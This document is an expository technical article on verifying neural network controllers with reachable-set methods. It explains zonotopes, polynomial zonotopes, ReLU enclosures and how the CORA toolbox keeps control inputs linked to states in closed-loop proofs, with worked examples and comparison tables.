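# Polynomial and constrained zonotopes for verifying neural network controllers

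## Neural controllers in a feedback loop and the sets that enclose their behaviour

A neural network controller steers a physical system by computing each command from measurements of the system's state, such as positions and speeds. It is trained on a finite number of examples, and good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour in the states between them. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee with a mathematical proof.

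Neural network verification can concern the network alone or the system it controls. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), a page about CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, gives an example of each. Open-loop verification proves a property of a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, for instance that an image classifier still gives the right label when the image is noisy. Closed-loop verification proves a property of a physical system while a network controls it, for instance that a car keeps a safe distance. The closed-loop problem is harder because each output of the network changes the inputs it receives next. Polynomial zonotopes and constrained zonotopes, which both extend the simpler zonotope, are two ways to describe the sets of states that a closed-loop proof has to track.

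### The sampled loop

A digital controller acts at intervals. At the start of each control cycle it reads the state x of the plant (the physical system) and computes an input u. That input then stays constant until the next reading, while the plant evolves according to a differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u, w),

where w stands for disturbances of bounded size. Between readings the controller is blind: if the state drifts somewhere dangerous, the input does not change until the cycle ends.

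*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem from a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. One car follows another, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The follower starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the lead car starts between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. Then the lead car brakes. For 5 seconds, the distance between the cars must not fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. This minimum is about 52 at the start, when the actual distance is between 79 and 100. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof must cover 50 control cycles.

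### Reachable sets and what a failed proof means

Simulating the two cars from a thousand starting points would leave infinitely many starting points untried. A verifier instead follows all of them at once. The reachable set at time t contains every state that the system can be in at that time, for every allowed start and disturbance:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t }.

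Here X₀ is the set of starting states and W is the set of possible disturbances. Safety also depends on what happens between readings, so a verifier needs the union of the reachable sets over each whole cycle as well as the reachable set at the end of the cycle.

Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that, for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, a set that contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. A method is sound if it always produces such a set. If a sound enclosure contains no unsafe states, no trajectory can enter them. To prove that the system reaches a goal, a verifier must show that the whole enclosure lies inside the goal region.

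Soundness carries over from one cycle to the next by induction. Let Φ be the true effect of one cycle, Rₖ the reachable set after k cycles, and R̂ₖ its enclosure. If R̂ₖ contains Rₖ, then Φ(R̂ₖ) contains Φ(Rₖ), and the verifier chooses R̂ₖ₊₁ to contain Φ(R̂ₖ). Xie and Alanwar (2026) set out this argument in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, and their verifier returns only PROVEN or UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN leaves open whether the system is unsafe, because an enclosure may overlap the unsafe states either when the system can reach them or when the enclosure includes states that the system can never reach. Proving the system unsafe requires an actual trajectory into the unsafe region, which is why CORA, according to Sasaki and colleagues, begins by simulating random runs in search of a violation.

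The computation for one cycle follows the loop itself. In the method that Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) present in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, the verifier first encloses the image of the current set under the network, meaning all the inputs that the controller might choose. It then joins states and inputs into one larger set, ideally without losing track of which input belongs to which state. Next it encloses the evolution of the extended system

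ẋ = f(x, u, w),  u̇ = 0,

in which the constant input counts as one more state variable that does not move. Finally it drops the input again and keeps the states, which become the starting set for the next cycle.

Small errors turn into large ones in that last step. Any state that the enclosure wrongly includes goes into the next cycle as if it were reachable, and the verifier must account for everything that could follow from it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the term "excess conservatism" for the coarse sets that can come from chaining one-step enclosures.

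### Zonotopes

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each state variable. Boxes require little computation, but they fit badly after a rotation. If a square is turned by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses it has sides √2 times as long. Turning that box by 45 degrees and enclosing it again multiplies the side length by another √2. After eight turns, the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long.

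A zonotope can turn with the motion. It consists of a centre c and generators g₁, …, g_q, which are vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }.

In the plane, a zonotope with two generators is a parallelogram, and one with more generators is a polygon with more sides. Every zonotope is convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points) and symmetric about its centre. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) picture a zonotope as the shadow of a q-dimensional cube. The factors range over the cube, and the generators project it into the state space.

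Writing the generators as the columns of a matrix G, and the set as ⟨c, G⟩, makes the two most common operations short. An affine map multiplies every point by a matrix W and adds a vector b, as each linear layer of a network does. The Minkowski sum adds every point of one set to every point of another, which is how a verifier widens a set by an error bound. For zonotopes,

W⟨c, G⟩ + b = ⟨Wc + b, WG⟩,

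⟨c₁, G₁⟩ ⊕ ⟨c₂, G₂⟩ = ⟨c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂]⟩.

Applying a linear map to a zonotope is a matrix multiplication, and taking the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes means adding their centres and putting their generator matrices side by side. Both operations are exact. In the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the computation needed for a Minkowski sum grows linearly with the dimension for zonotopes and exponentially for polytopes stored as lists of inequalities. Every sum adds generators, so verifiers occasionally have to reduce their number by order reduction, which replaces the set with a slightly larger one.

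### Passing a ReLU neuron

A network applies an activation function to each neuron separately between its linear layers. The most common is the ReLU function, max(0, x). Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron leaves its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, its output is zero. In both cases the zonotope can be propagated exactly. If l < 0 < u, the function's graph bends inside the range, and no zonotope can represent it exactly.

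The standard remedy is to cover the bent graph with a band between two parallel lines, and it comes from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. The lower line goes through the bend at the origin. The upper one joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so both have slope λ = u/(u − l). The output is then

y = λx + μ ± μ,  with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

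The ± term becomes a new generator with its own factor. For l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so y = x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. The band is 0.5 high, so its area over the input range of length 2 is 1.

A flat band over the same range would have to reach from 0 to 1, giving it an area of 2, and a band of slope 1 would have the same area. Singh and colleagues prove that a slope of u/(u − l) minimises the area for any range that contains zero. They optimise each neuron separately because minimising the volume of the whole output set would take too much computation. Their construction also covers sigmoid and tanh. For these functions, both lines have the smaller of the slopes at l and u, and each passes through one end of the curve. For tanh on [−1, 1] this gives a gap of about 0.68, wider than the ReLU band on the same range.

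The ReLU band over an input range [l, u] has area −ul. Doubling the range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] therefore doubles the gap and quadruples the area. A looser input set increases the error that a neuron adds, and this happens again at every layer and in every cycle.

Koller and colleagues work through an example with two neurons. The input is a square around the origin, and a linear layer rotates it by 45 degrees and shifts it, giving centre (1, 0) and generators (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). The first neuron's input then lies in [0, 2], so it passes unchanged. The second neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so it needs the band just described. The result has centre (1, 1/4) and three generators: (1/2, 1/4), (−1/2, 1/4) and, for the new error, (0, 1/4). Its second coordinate ranges from −1/2 to 1, although a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. The exact image is a triangle of area 1, and the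 enclosing zonotope has area 2.

### Why the true image is not convex

In that example the exact image was convex, and the zonotope was merely too big. Often the exact image is not convex, so no convex set can match it. Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). At least one of them is always zero, so the outputs form an L made of the segments from (0, 1) to the origin and from the origin to (1, 0). No input produces the point (1/2, 1/2), but every convex set that contains the L also contains that point, because it lies halfway between the L's two ends. If (1/2, 1/2) is unsafe, a verifier cannot prove this network safe with any convex enclosure of the L.

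ReLU networks fold sets this way into flat pieces. Sigmoid and tanh networks bend them smoothly, so a straight segment of inputs usually becomes a curve. The plant also adds curvature. Althoff and colleagues note that linear dynamics keep a convex set convex, but nonlinear dynamics generally do not. A convex enclosure may still be good enough when the starting set is small or the safety margin is wide, though Kochdumper and colleagues judge that it is often too loose for neural networks.

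For ReLU networks, an exact alternative is to split the set in two whenever a neuron's input can have either sign, cutting it where the input is zero. The neuron outputs zero on one side and leaves its input unchanged on the other, so each part can be propagated exactly and stays convex. Each split can double the number of parts, so the exact image for a network with v neurons can consist of up to 2^v convex sets. For the cruise controller above, which has 100 neurons, this upper bound is about 10^30.

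Networks with few inputs have far fewer linear pieces than this upper bound. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a single layer with n neurons and d inputs has a maximum of exactly C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) pieces. Fifty neurons with two inputs can thus produce at most 1 + 50 + 1225 = 1276 pieces, whereas the upper bound is 2^50, or about 10^15. For deep networks, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that the typical number grows like the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, which should make small controllers easier to verify in open loop.

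The feedback loop removes much of the advantage of computing exact images. Each set that leaves one cycle enters the network again in the next, where it may split further. If every set split in two just once per cycle, the cruise-control problem would end with 2^50 sets after its fifty cycles. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early closed-loop verifiers, which computed exact images, merged the growing number of sets into convex hulls or boxes, often with a large loss of precision. Merging added back points that the exact computation had excluded.

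### Which set to carry forward

A verifier thus needs a single set representation that is compact enough to use over many cycles and close enough to the true shape to prove something at the end. One candidate, the constrained zonotope, is a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy linear constraints, so it can represent any bounded convex polytope. Another, the polynomial zonotope, allows products and powers of its factors, so it can have curved edges and be nonconvex. The table, which follows the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, shows which operations can be computed exactly on each candidate.

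| Set | Affine map | Minkowski sum | Quadratic map | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | no | yes | no | yes |
| Zonotope | yes | yes | no | no |
| Constrained zonotope | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | yes | no |

Exact quadratic maps let a verifier replace the straight band around a neuron with a curved one. Exact intersections let it cut away part of a set, such as the part it has already proved safe. The verifier still needs enclosures even with both operations. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, because polynomials can describe only curves that satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities, and the sigmoid contains an exponential, which cannot be described this way.

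Tool builders have not settled on one set representation. Of the four tools in the 2026 competition, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. A richer set takes more computing time in every cycle, and that time could instead be used to split the starting set into small parts and propagate a plain zonotope from each. Whether the richer set is worth the extra time depends on how much of its added precision is kept from one cycle to the next.

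## Polynomial zonotopes: carrying one nonconvex set through a network

A verifier can use convex sets if it splits them often enough, because a small piece of a curved set is almost flat. But the extra pieces take a lot of computation in a closed loop, so Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, prefer to keep a single polynomial zonotope, which can curve to follow the true image and records how the outputs of different neurons vary together.

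### Definition and a worked example

In a zonotope, each generator has a factor of its own. In a polynomial zonotope, some generators have products and powers of shared factors instead:

PZ = { c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ lies between −1 and 1 },

with mᵢ(α) = α₁^E(1,i) · α₂^E(2,i) · … · α_p^E(p,i).

The vectors gᵢ are the dependent generators and the vectors hⱼ are the independent generators. Each mᵢ(α) is a monomial whose exponents form column i of the exponent matrix E, which has one row for each factor. Changing α₁ moves a point along every generator whose monomial contains α₁, while changing β₁ moves it only along h₁. Without dependent generators, the set is an ordinary zonotope. The short notation is ⟨c, G, G_I, E⟩, where the columns of G are the dependent generators and those of G_I are the independent ones.

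Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the definition with a set in the plane:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

Its exponent matrix forms the lower two rows of this table:

| Dependent generator | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of α₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exponent of α₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The centre and the generator (2, 0) give a horizontal segment from (2, 4) to (6, 4). The generator (1, 2) extends the segment to a parallelogram with corners (7, 6), (3, 6), (1, 2) and (5, 2). Up to this point the set is a zonotope.

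The generator (2, 2) changes that, because it is multiplied by the monomial α₁³α₂. The values of α₁ and α₂ that give a point of the parallelogram therefore also determine how far that point moves. At the corner (7, 6) both factors are 1, so the corner moves by (2, 2) to (9, 8). At (3, 6) only α₁ is −1, so the corner moves by (−2, −2) to (1, 4). At (5, 2) only α₂ is −1, and the corner moves by the same amount to (3, 0). At (1, 2) both are −1 and the signs cancel, so the corner moves by (2, 2) to (3, 4). Points with α₁ = 0 stay where they are. The independent generator (1, 0) then widens the set by 1 on the left and on the right.

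The finished set is not convex. It contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint, (1, 2), because every point in it at height 2 has a horizontal coordinate of at least 2. The set is nonconvex because the factors are shared. If (2, 2) had its own factor, the result would be a convex polygon. The curved edges come from the cube in α₁³α₂. With α₁α₂ instead, the four moved corners would be the same, but the edges between them would be straight.

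Shared factors also prevent a common error. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, who developed a closely related family of sets, give the simplest case in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023). Subtracting a quantity that ranges over [−1, 1] from itself should give 0, but a program that stores only the range computes [−1, 1] minus [−1, 1] and gets [−2, 2]. To avoid this, an implementation gives each dependent factor an identifying number, so that it can match the same factor in two different sets and combine the terms.

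### From nonlinear plants to a sparse form

Polynomial zonotopes were developed to handle nonlinear plant dynamics before anyone used them for networks. Earlier methods replaced the dynamics with a linear approximation plus an error term, and split the reachable set when the error became too large. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) instead used a quadratic approximation and bounded the remaining error. Enclosing the curved result in a convex set would have lost the accuracy gained, so the paper represented it with a polynomial zonotope.

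One of Althoff's experiments separates the effect of the set from the effect of the approximation. The plant is a strongly nonlinear biological model of ageing with nine state variables, and the starting set is 20 times as wide in every variable as in an earlier study. The computation runs to time 0.01.

| Approximation of the dynamics | Set | First split | Sets at the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
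| Quadratic | Polynomial zonotope | none | 1 | 1,180 s |
| Quadratic | Zonotope | at 0.005 | 6 | 4,121 s |
| Linear | Zonotope | at 0.00009 | 98 | 18,316 s |

The two quadratic runs differ only in the type of set, and both sets had the same total number of generators. The polynomial zonotope avoided all splitting and gave the tightest enclosure. The running times are a weaker measure of how much computation each set needs, because 1,121 of the 1,180 seconds went into bounding the error of the quadratic approximation. The example was also fairly favorable to splitting, because a single variable caused most of the error and the verifier therefore split mainly in one direction. If several variables had needed splitting, the number of pieces would have grown exponentially with their number.

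A second test used the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system whose trajectories settle into a loop. The polynomial zonotope followed a full turn of the loop without splitting, while a plain zonotope with the same number of generators grew without limit.

The 2013 form reserved a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree, even products the set did not use. For 20 factors and degree 10, that makes 30,045,015 generators. In *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) introduced the exponent matrix, which lists only the products that occur, so a set with one product needs one generator. The maximum degree also no longer has to be fixed in advance. They proved that every bounded polytope can be written as a sparse polynomial zonotope, so the representation covers the convex shapes that rival representations cover, as well as curved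 ones. The sparse form is now the usual one. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) recently applied a matrix version to bound the variations in networks built from analog circuits.

### Through the network, layer by layer

Kochdumper and colleagues carried the idea over to networks by approximating each neuron with a quadratic polynomial. For every layer, their algorithm takes these steps:

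1. Apply each neuron's weights and bias to the current set. This gives the set of that neuron's possible inputs.
2. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u for those inputs.
3. Choose a quadratic polynomial g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that approximates the activation function between l and u.
4. Compute the image of the input set under g.
5. Bound the difference between the activation function and g on [l, u].
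6. Combine the images for all neurons into one set and add the error bounds.

The two-neuron network with the L-shaped image, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), is small enough to work through by hand. Its starting set is x = α, and the point to exclude is (1/2, 1/2).

The affine map in step 1 is exact:

W⟨c, G, G_I, E⟩ + b = ⟨Wc + b, WG, WG_I, E⟩.

The exponent matrix does not change, so all neurons in a layer still share the same factors. In the example, the inputs to the two neurons are α and −α.

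In step 2, the algorithm bounds each generator's contribution separately and adds up the results. A monomial usually ranges over [−1, 1], so a generator g contributes ±|g|. If all the exponents in a monomial are even, it cannot be negative, so it ranges only over [0, 1] and its generator contributes g/2 ± |g|/2, which is half as wide. In the example, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1].

On this range, one of Kochdumper and colleagues' formulas for step 3 gives g(x) = (x + 1)²/4. The substitution in step 4 adds no error and gives the images 1/4 + α/2 + α²/4 for one neuron and 1/4 − α/2 + α²/4 for the other.

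Step 4 is not always exact. Write a neuron's input as c + D + B, where D contains the dependent terms and B the independent ones. Its square is

c² + 2cD + 2cB + D² + 2DB + B².

Multiplying two monomials adds their exponents, so D² again consists of dependent generators and is exact. The terms 2DB and B² contain products with independent factors, which the definition does not allow. The algorithm replaces each of these products with a new independent factor, which loses the product's dependence on the original factors. For squares, it first writes β² as 1/2 + (2β² − 1)/2 and replaces only 2β² − 1, which ranges over [−1, 1]. This keeps the range of β² at [0, 1] instead of widening it to [−1, 1].

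For example, if x = α + β₁/2, then x² = α² + αβ₁ + β₁²/4, which the algorithm encloses by α² + β₂ + 1/8 + β₃/8. This expression can be as low as −1, although a square is never negative. Treating the independent factors as dependent ones would give the exact image, but Kochdumper and colleagues accept the enclosure to save computing time. The example's first layer has no independent generators, so it doesn't need this enclosure.

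Step 5 finds that max(0, x) minus g(x) lies between −1/4 and 0. Step 6 writes this interval as −1/8 ± 1/8, shifts the centre by −1/8 and adds an independent generator for each neuron, because the error at one neuron need not match the error at another. The finished enclosure is

(1/8, 1/8) + (1/2, −1/2)α + (1/4, 1/4)α² + (1/8, 0)β₁ + (0, 1/8)β₂.

This set does not contain (1/2, 1/2). The errors can only lower the outputs, so the first output reaches 1/2 only if (1 + α)²/4 is at least 1/2, which requires α to be at least 0.41. The second output reaches 1/2 only if α is at most −0.41. No value of α satisfies both conditions. With a centre and four generators, the set therefore excludes a point that every convex enclosure must include, and the verifier has had to follow only one set.

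The even-power rule tightens the bounds in the next layer. A neuron that adds the two outputs receives 1/4 + α²/2 + β₁/8 + β₂/8. With α² between 0 and 1, this input has bounds 0 and 1, so a ReLU neuron passes it on unchanged and adds no error. If the algorithm had let α² range over [−1, 1], the lower bound would have been −1/2, and the algorithm would have had to approximate this neuron too.

### Choosing the quadratic and bounding its error

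Any quadratic polynomial gives a sound enclosure if the verifier adds a correct bound on its error. Kochdumper and colleagues describe three ways to choose the polynomial.

Polynomial regression works for every activation function. It samples the function at evenly spaced points in [l, u], ten in the experiments, and finds the polynomial with the smallest average squared error at those points.

For ReLU there is also a closed-form expression. It requires the polynomial to be zero at l, with zero slope there, and to equal u at u. These three conditions determine

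g(x) = u(x − l)² / (u − l)².

For sigmoid and tanh, a second-order Taylor expansion around the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 is available:

g(x) = μ(m) + μ′(m)(x − m) + μ″(m)(x − m)²/2,

where μ is the activation function. The expansion is most accurate near m. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole range.

The way to bound the error depends on the activation function. ReLU is zero on [l, 0] and equal to x on [0, u], so on each part its difference from g is a quadratic polynomial. The difference is largest or smallest at the ends of a part or where its derivative is zero, so checking these points gives the exact error range.

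For a smooth activation function, the algorithm instead samples the difference μ(x) − g(x) on a fine grid. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, that of tanh never exceeds 1, and the slope of g is easy to bound, which together give a bound M on the steepness of the difference. If neighbouring samples are at most δ/M apart, the difference cannot change by more than δ between them. Adding δ to the largest sampled difference and subtracting δ from the smallest therefore gives sound bounds. Kochdumper and colleagues use δ = 0.001. For tanh on [−1, 1], approximated by a line of slope 0.82, that takes about 1,600 samples per neuron.

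The closed form's accuracy depends on where zero lies in the input range. On [−1, 1], the error range is [−0.25, 0], half as wide as the linear band (0.5). On [−1, 9], the error range is [−0.09, 1.78], about 1.87 wide, while the linear band is only 0.9 wide. On a general input range [l, u], the minimum error is −ul²/(u − l)², at x = 0. If u is larger than |l|, the parabola also falls below the line y = x on the positive side, and the maximum error is (u + l)²/(4u).

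Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the closed form becomes less accurate when either bound is much larger than the other. However, it is worse than the linear band only when u exceeds about 4.4 times |l|. When |l| is larger than u, its error range is |l|/(u + |l|) times as wide as the band's, so it is always narrower.

The following table applies each method's formulas to four ranges and gives the width of the error range, without the margin δ.

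| Function and range | Linear band | Closed form | Regression, 10 samples | Taylor expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| ReLU on [−1, 9] | 0.90 | 1.87 | 0.79 | – |
| ReLU on [−9, 1] | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | – |
| tanh on [−1, 1] | 0.68 | – | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On [−1, 1], both approximations of tanh are straight lines because the function is symmetric about the origin, which makes the quadratic term vanish. Regression still does much better because it fits its line to the whole range, while the Taylor expansion uses the slope at the midpoint. Kochdumper and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that regression usually beat the Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh.

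In their experiments with ReLU, however, the closed form usually enclosed the network's image more tightly than regression, even though regression has the narrowest error range in every ReLU row of the table. Tightness evidently depends on more than the error range of a single neuron, probably because of how the algorithm computes bounds.

### A tighter set with looser bounds

In the rotated-square example of Koller, Ladner and Althoff, the closed-form quadratic reduces the enclosure's area from 2 to 1.5. The exact image has area 1, so the quadratic removes half of the excess area.

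The second neuron's input in that example is (α₁ + α₂)/2, which ranges over [−1, 1]. The closed form encloses its output in a set that ranges from −0.25 to 1, compared with −0.5 to 1 for the zonotope. But the algorithm doesn't compute that range exactly. It bounds α₁, α₂, α₁α₂ and the squares separately, as if they could all take their worst values together, and gets [−0.625, 1]. A next-layer neuron that takes this output as input would therefore get a looser lower bound from the polynomial zonotope than from the plain zonotope, even though the polynomial zonotope is the smaller set. Regression does worse, with computed bounds of about −0.71 and 1.07, because its quadratic coefficient is 0.43, compared with 0.25 for the closed form, so more of the output is in terms that the algorithm bounds separately.

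With higher powers the loss can be much larger. Ladner and Althoff's 2024 paper contains the set

(2, 2) + (1, 2)α₁α₂⁴ + (−1, 3)α₁α₂².

In the first coordinate, the two generators nearly cancel, and the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. Giving the monomials separate factors prevents this cancellation, and the range becomes [0, 4], eight times as wide. Kochdumper and Althoff mention better methods of bounding a polynomial, including Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation. But a network needs bounds for every neuron, and Kochdumper and colleagues consider exact bounds computationally infeasible at that scale.

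The final safety check has the same weakness. In the L-shaped example, the enclosing zonotope of the finished set still contains (1/2, 1/2), so a check based on it fails. The verifier can divide the range of α at zero and check each half. For positive α the second output is at most 1/4, and for negative α the first output is at most 1/4, so neither half contains the bad point. This is also a form of splitting, but it takes less computation because it divides a finished formula and requires no further pass through the network.

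### Mixing quadratic and linear layers

Using a quadratic approximation in every layer would soon make the set unmanageable, because each layer doubles the polynomial degree. With five input factors, two quadratic layers allow at most 125 different monomials, while six allow more than 11 million. Order reduction between layers can limit this growth.

For some layers, the algorithm can also use a linear approximation, the band of Singh and colleagues, which counts as a quadratic polynomial with a₁ = 0. (Kochdumper and colleagues print its lower and upper error bounds in reverse order.) A linear approximation creates no new monomials, and it preserves the curvature from earlier layers because a curved set remains curved under a linear map. The verifier can therefore combine polynomial zonotopes with linear approximations, adding quadratic terms only where they help most.

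Kochdumper and colleagues used such a mixture on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The first two layers used quadratic approximations obtained by regression, and the others used linear ones. The formulas support putting the quadratic layers first. At the start there are few monomials to multiply and no independent generators, so the quadratic image is exact. Later layers have accumulated error terms, so the formulas can only enclose the image. On this open-loop benchmark, the verifier still had to split the input set recursively to settle every property.

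Choosing the layers by hand requires experience with the network, and Kochdumper and colleagues left an automatic choice to future work. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates the choice neuron by neuron. If a proof fails, the method multiplies derivatives through the remaining layers to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the output. It uses this sensitivity to select neurons, gives them polynomials of higher degree and tries again, until the proof succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. It also reuses time-consuming computations from earlier attempts.

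Ladner and Althoff's method treats approximation errors as dependent generators. This keeps later polynomial images exact but adds factors. On a random network with one linear and one sigmoid layer, the enclosures fitted the image more closely as their degree rose from 1 to 5, and the degree-5 enclosure followed a gap in the image's outline. Ladner and Althoff report that the method is up to a thousand times faster than a naive approach. It never splits the set, so each control cycle in a closed loop still begins with one set.

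## How CORA keeps the control input tied to the state

Even an exact output set for the controller is not enough to verify a feedback loop. The set contains every input the controller can produce, but it does not show which state leads to which input, and the plant's behavior depends on the state and the input together.

### A stable loop that appears to diverge

Take a plant with one state variable that moves at the commanded speed, ẋ = u, and a controller that sets u = −x/2 once per second. Over one control cycle the state changes by u, so

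x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) = x(k)/2.

If x(0) lies between −1 and 1, the true range halves in every cycle. After five cycles its half-width is 1/32, or about 0.03.

Suppose a verifier stores only the range of each variable. In the first cycle, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−1/2, 1/2], and both ranges are exact. The verifier adds them and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which includes the sum of x = 1 and u = 1/2, even though the controller outputs u = −1/2 when x = 1. The computed half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 in every cycle and reaches 7.6 after five, which is 243 times the true value. A better analysis of the network would not help, because the output range is already exact for the range of states given to the network.

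With a shared factor the problem disappears. If x = α, then u = −α/2, and their sum is α/2.

A real network adds approximation errors. Two ReLU neurons can compute the same control law using u = −max(0, x)/2 + max(0, −x)/2. A verifier can enclose these neurons with either the closed-form quadratic or the linear band. The half-widths after five cycles are as follows.

| Enclosure of the network | Link between x and u kept | Link forgotten |
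|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| Closed-form quadratic | 0.10 | 11.3 |
| Linear band | 0.24 | 16.4 |

The linear band is the crudest of the three, but when the control input stays linked to the state, it gives a set 32 times narrower than exact outputs give without that link.

The same loss can occur within a single cycle if a verifier computes several plant steps while the input stays constant. Trapiello and colleagues give the example x(1) = −x(0) + u(0) and x(2) = −x(1) + u(0), where x(0) and u(0) each lie in [−1, 1]. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x(2) = x(0), so the range of x(2) is [−1, 1]. A verifier that treats u(0) as a new unknown in the second step gets [−3, 3].

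Many closed-loop verifiers use one tool for the network and another for the plant. Trapiello and colleagues point out that the dependence between state and control input is lost when a set passes from one tool to the other. Their examples include NNV, which paired CORA's plant analysis with star sets for the network. Other methods keep this dependence but drop the dependences between one cycle and the next. Kochdumper and colleagues see a similar loss in JuliaReach when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes.

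### One set for states and inputs

CORA avoids the handover by using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. This requires an addition that preserves the factors the two sets share. In their 2024 paper, Ladner and Althoff define a Minkowski sum and an exact addition that produce the same generators and differ only in the exponent matrix. The Minkowski sum gives each set its own rows, and so its own factors, while exact addition places the two exponent matrices side by side in the same rows, so both sets use the same factors. For x = α and u = −α/2, the Minkowski sum is α₁ − α₂/2, with a half-width of 1.5, and exact addition gives α/2, with a half-width of 0.5.

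The closed-loop algorithm applies the same idea when it joins states and inputs. It first propagates the current state set through the controller, layer by layer. Each quadratic map appends its new monomials to the right of the existing ones, so the exponent matrix of the inputs begins with that of the states. If the states form the set ⟨c₁, G₁, H₁, E₁⟩, where H₁ contains the independent generators, the inputs have the form ⟨c₂, [G₂ Ĝ₂], [H₂ Ĥ₂], [E₁ E₂]⟩. The hats mark generators that the network adds.

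The Cartesian product of two sets contains every pair of a point from one and a point from the other. Kochdumper and colleagues use a special version that keeps only the pairs with matching factors. With semicolons separating the rows, the joint set has

- centre [c₁; c₂],
- dependent generators [G₁ 0; G₂ Ĝ₂],
- independent generators [H₁ 0; H₂ Ĥ₂],
- exponent matrix [E₁ E₂].

Each column of G₂ is directly below the corresponding column of G₁, so changing a factor moves the state and the input together. The same holds for H₁ and H₂. If an approximation error from an earlier cycle has shifted the state, the joint set therefore includes at least the linear part of the controller's response to that shift.

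For the two-neuron controller with quadratic enclosures, the squared terms of the neurons cancel, and the joint set of pairs (x, u) is

(1, −1/2)α + (0, −1/16)β₁ + (0, 1/16)β₂.

This is a thin parallelogram around the line u = −x/2, with an area of 0.5. The box formed by the two separate ranges has an area of 2.5.

The algorithm starts from this joint set and encloses the states the extended system can reach, both at the end of the cycle and over the whole time between readings. It then removes the input by deleting its rows, but keeps the factors. In the example, the new state set is α/2 − β₁/16 + β₂/16, where α is still the factor that described the starting state. The algorithm passes this set to the network and repeats the cycle.

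### Following the plant between readings

The plant step can use any reachability method for nonlinear systems. Kochdumper and colleagues chose conservative polynomialization because it works especially well with polynomial zonotopes, which Althoff introduced for this method in 2013. The method replaces the dynamics with a Taylor polynomial and adds a set that contains the error.

Let z contain the states and inputs together, let z* be a point near the middle of the current set, and let d = z − z*. Each component of the dynamics then satisfies

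fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*)ᵀd + ½ dᵀHᵢ(z*)d + Lᵢ(z),

where ∇fᵢ is the vector of first derivatives, Hᵢ the matrix of second derivatives and Lᵢ the remainder. Disturbances can enter as further components of z. The method is conservative because it bounds the remainder over all the states that the system might visit during the time step, instead of dropping it.

The matrix exponential gives the exact solution of the linear part. The algorithm evaluates the quadratic part on the set at the start of the time step, where the factors are known, and uses exact addition to combine the result with the linear part. The quadratic part changes as the state moves, so a further error set has to cover that change.

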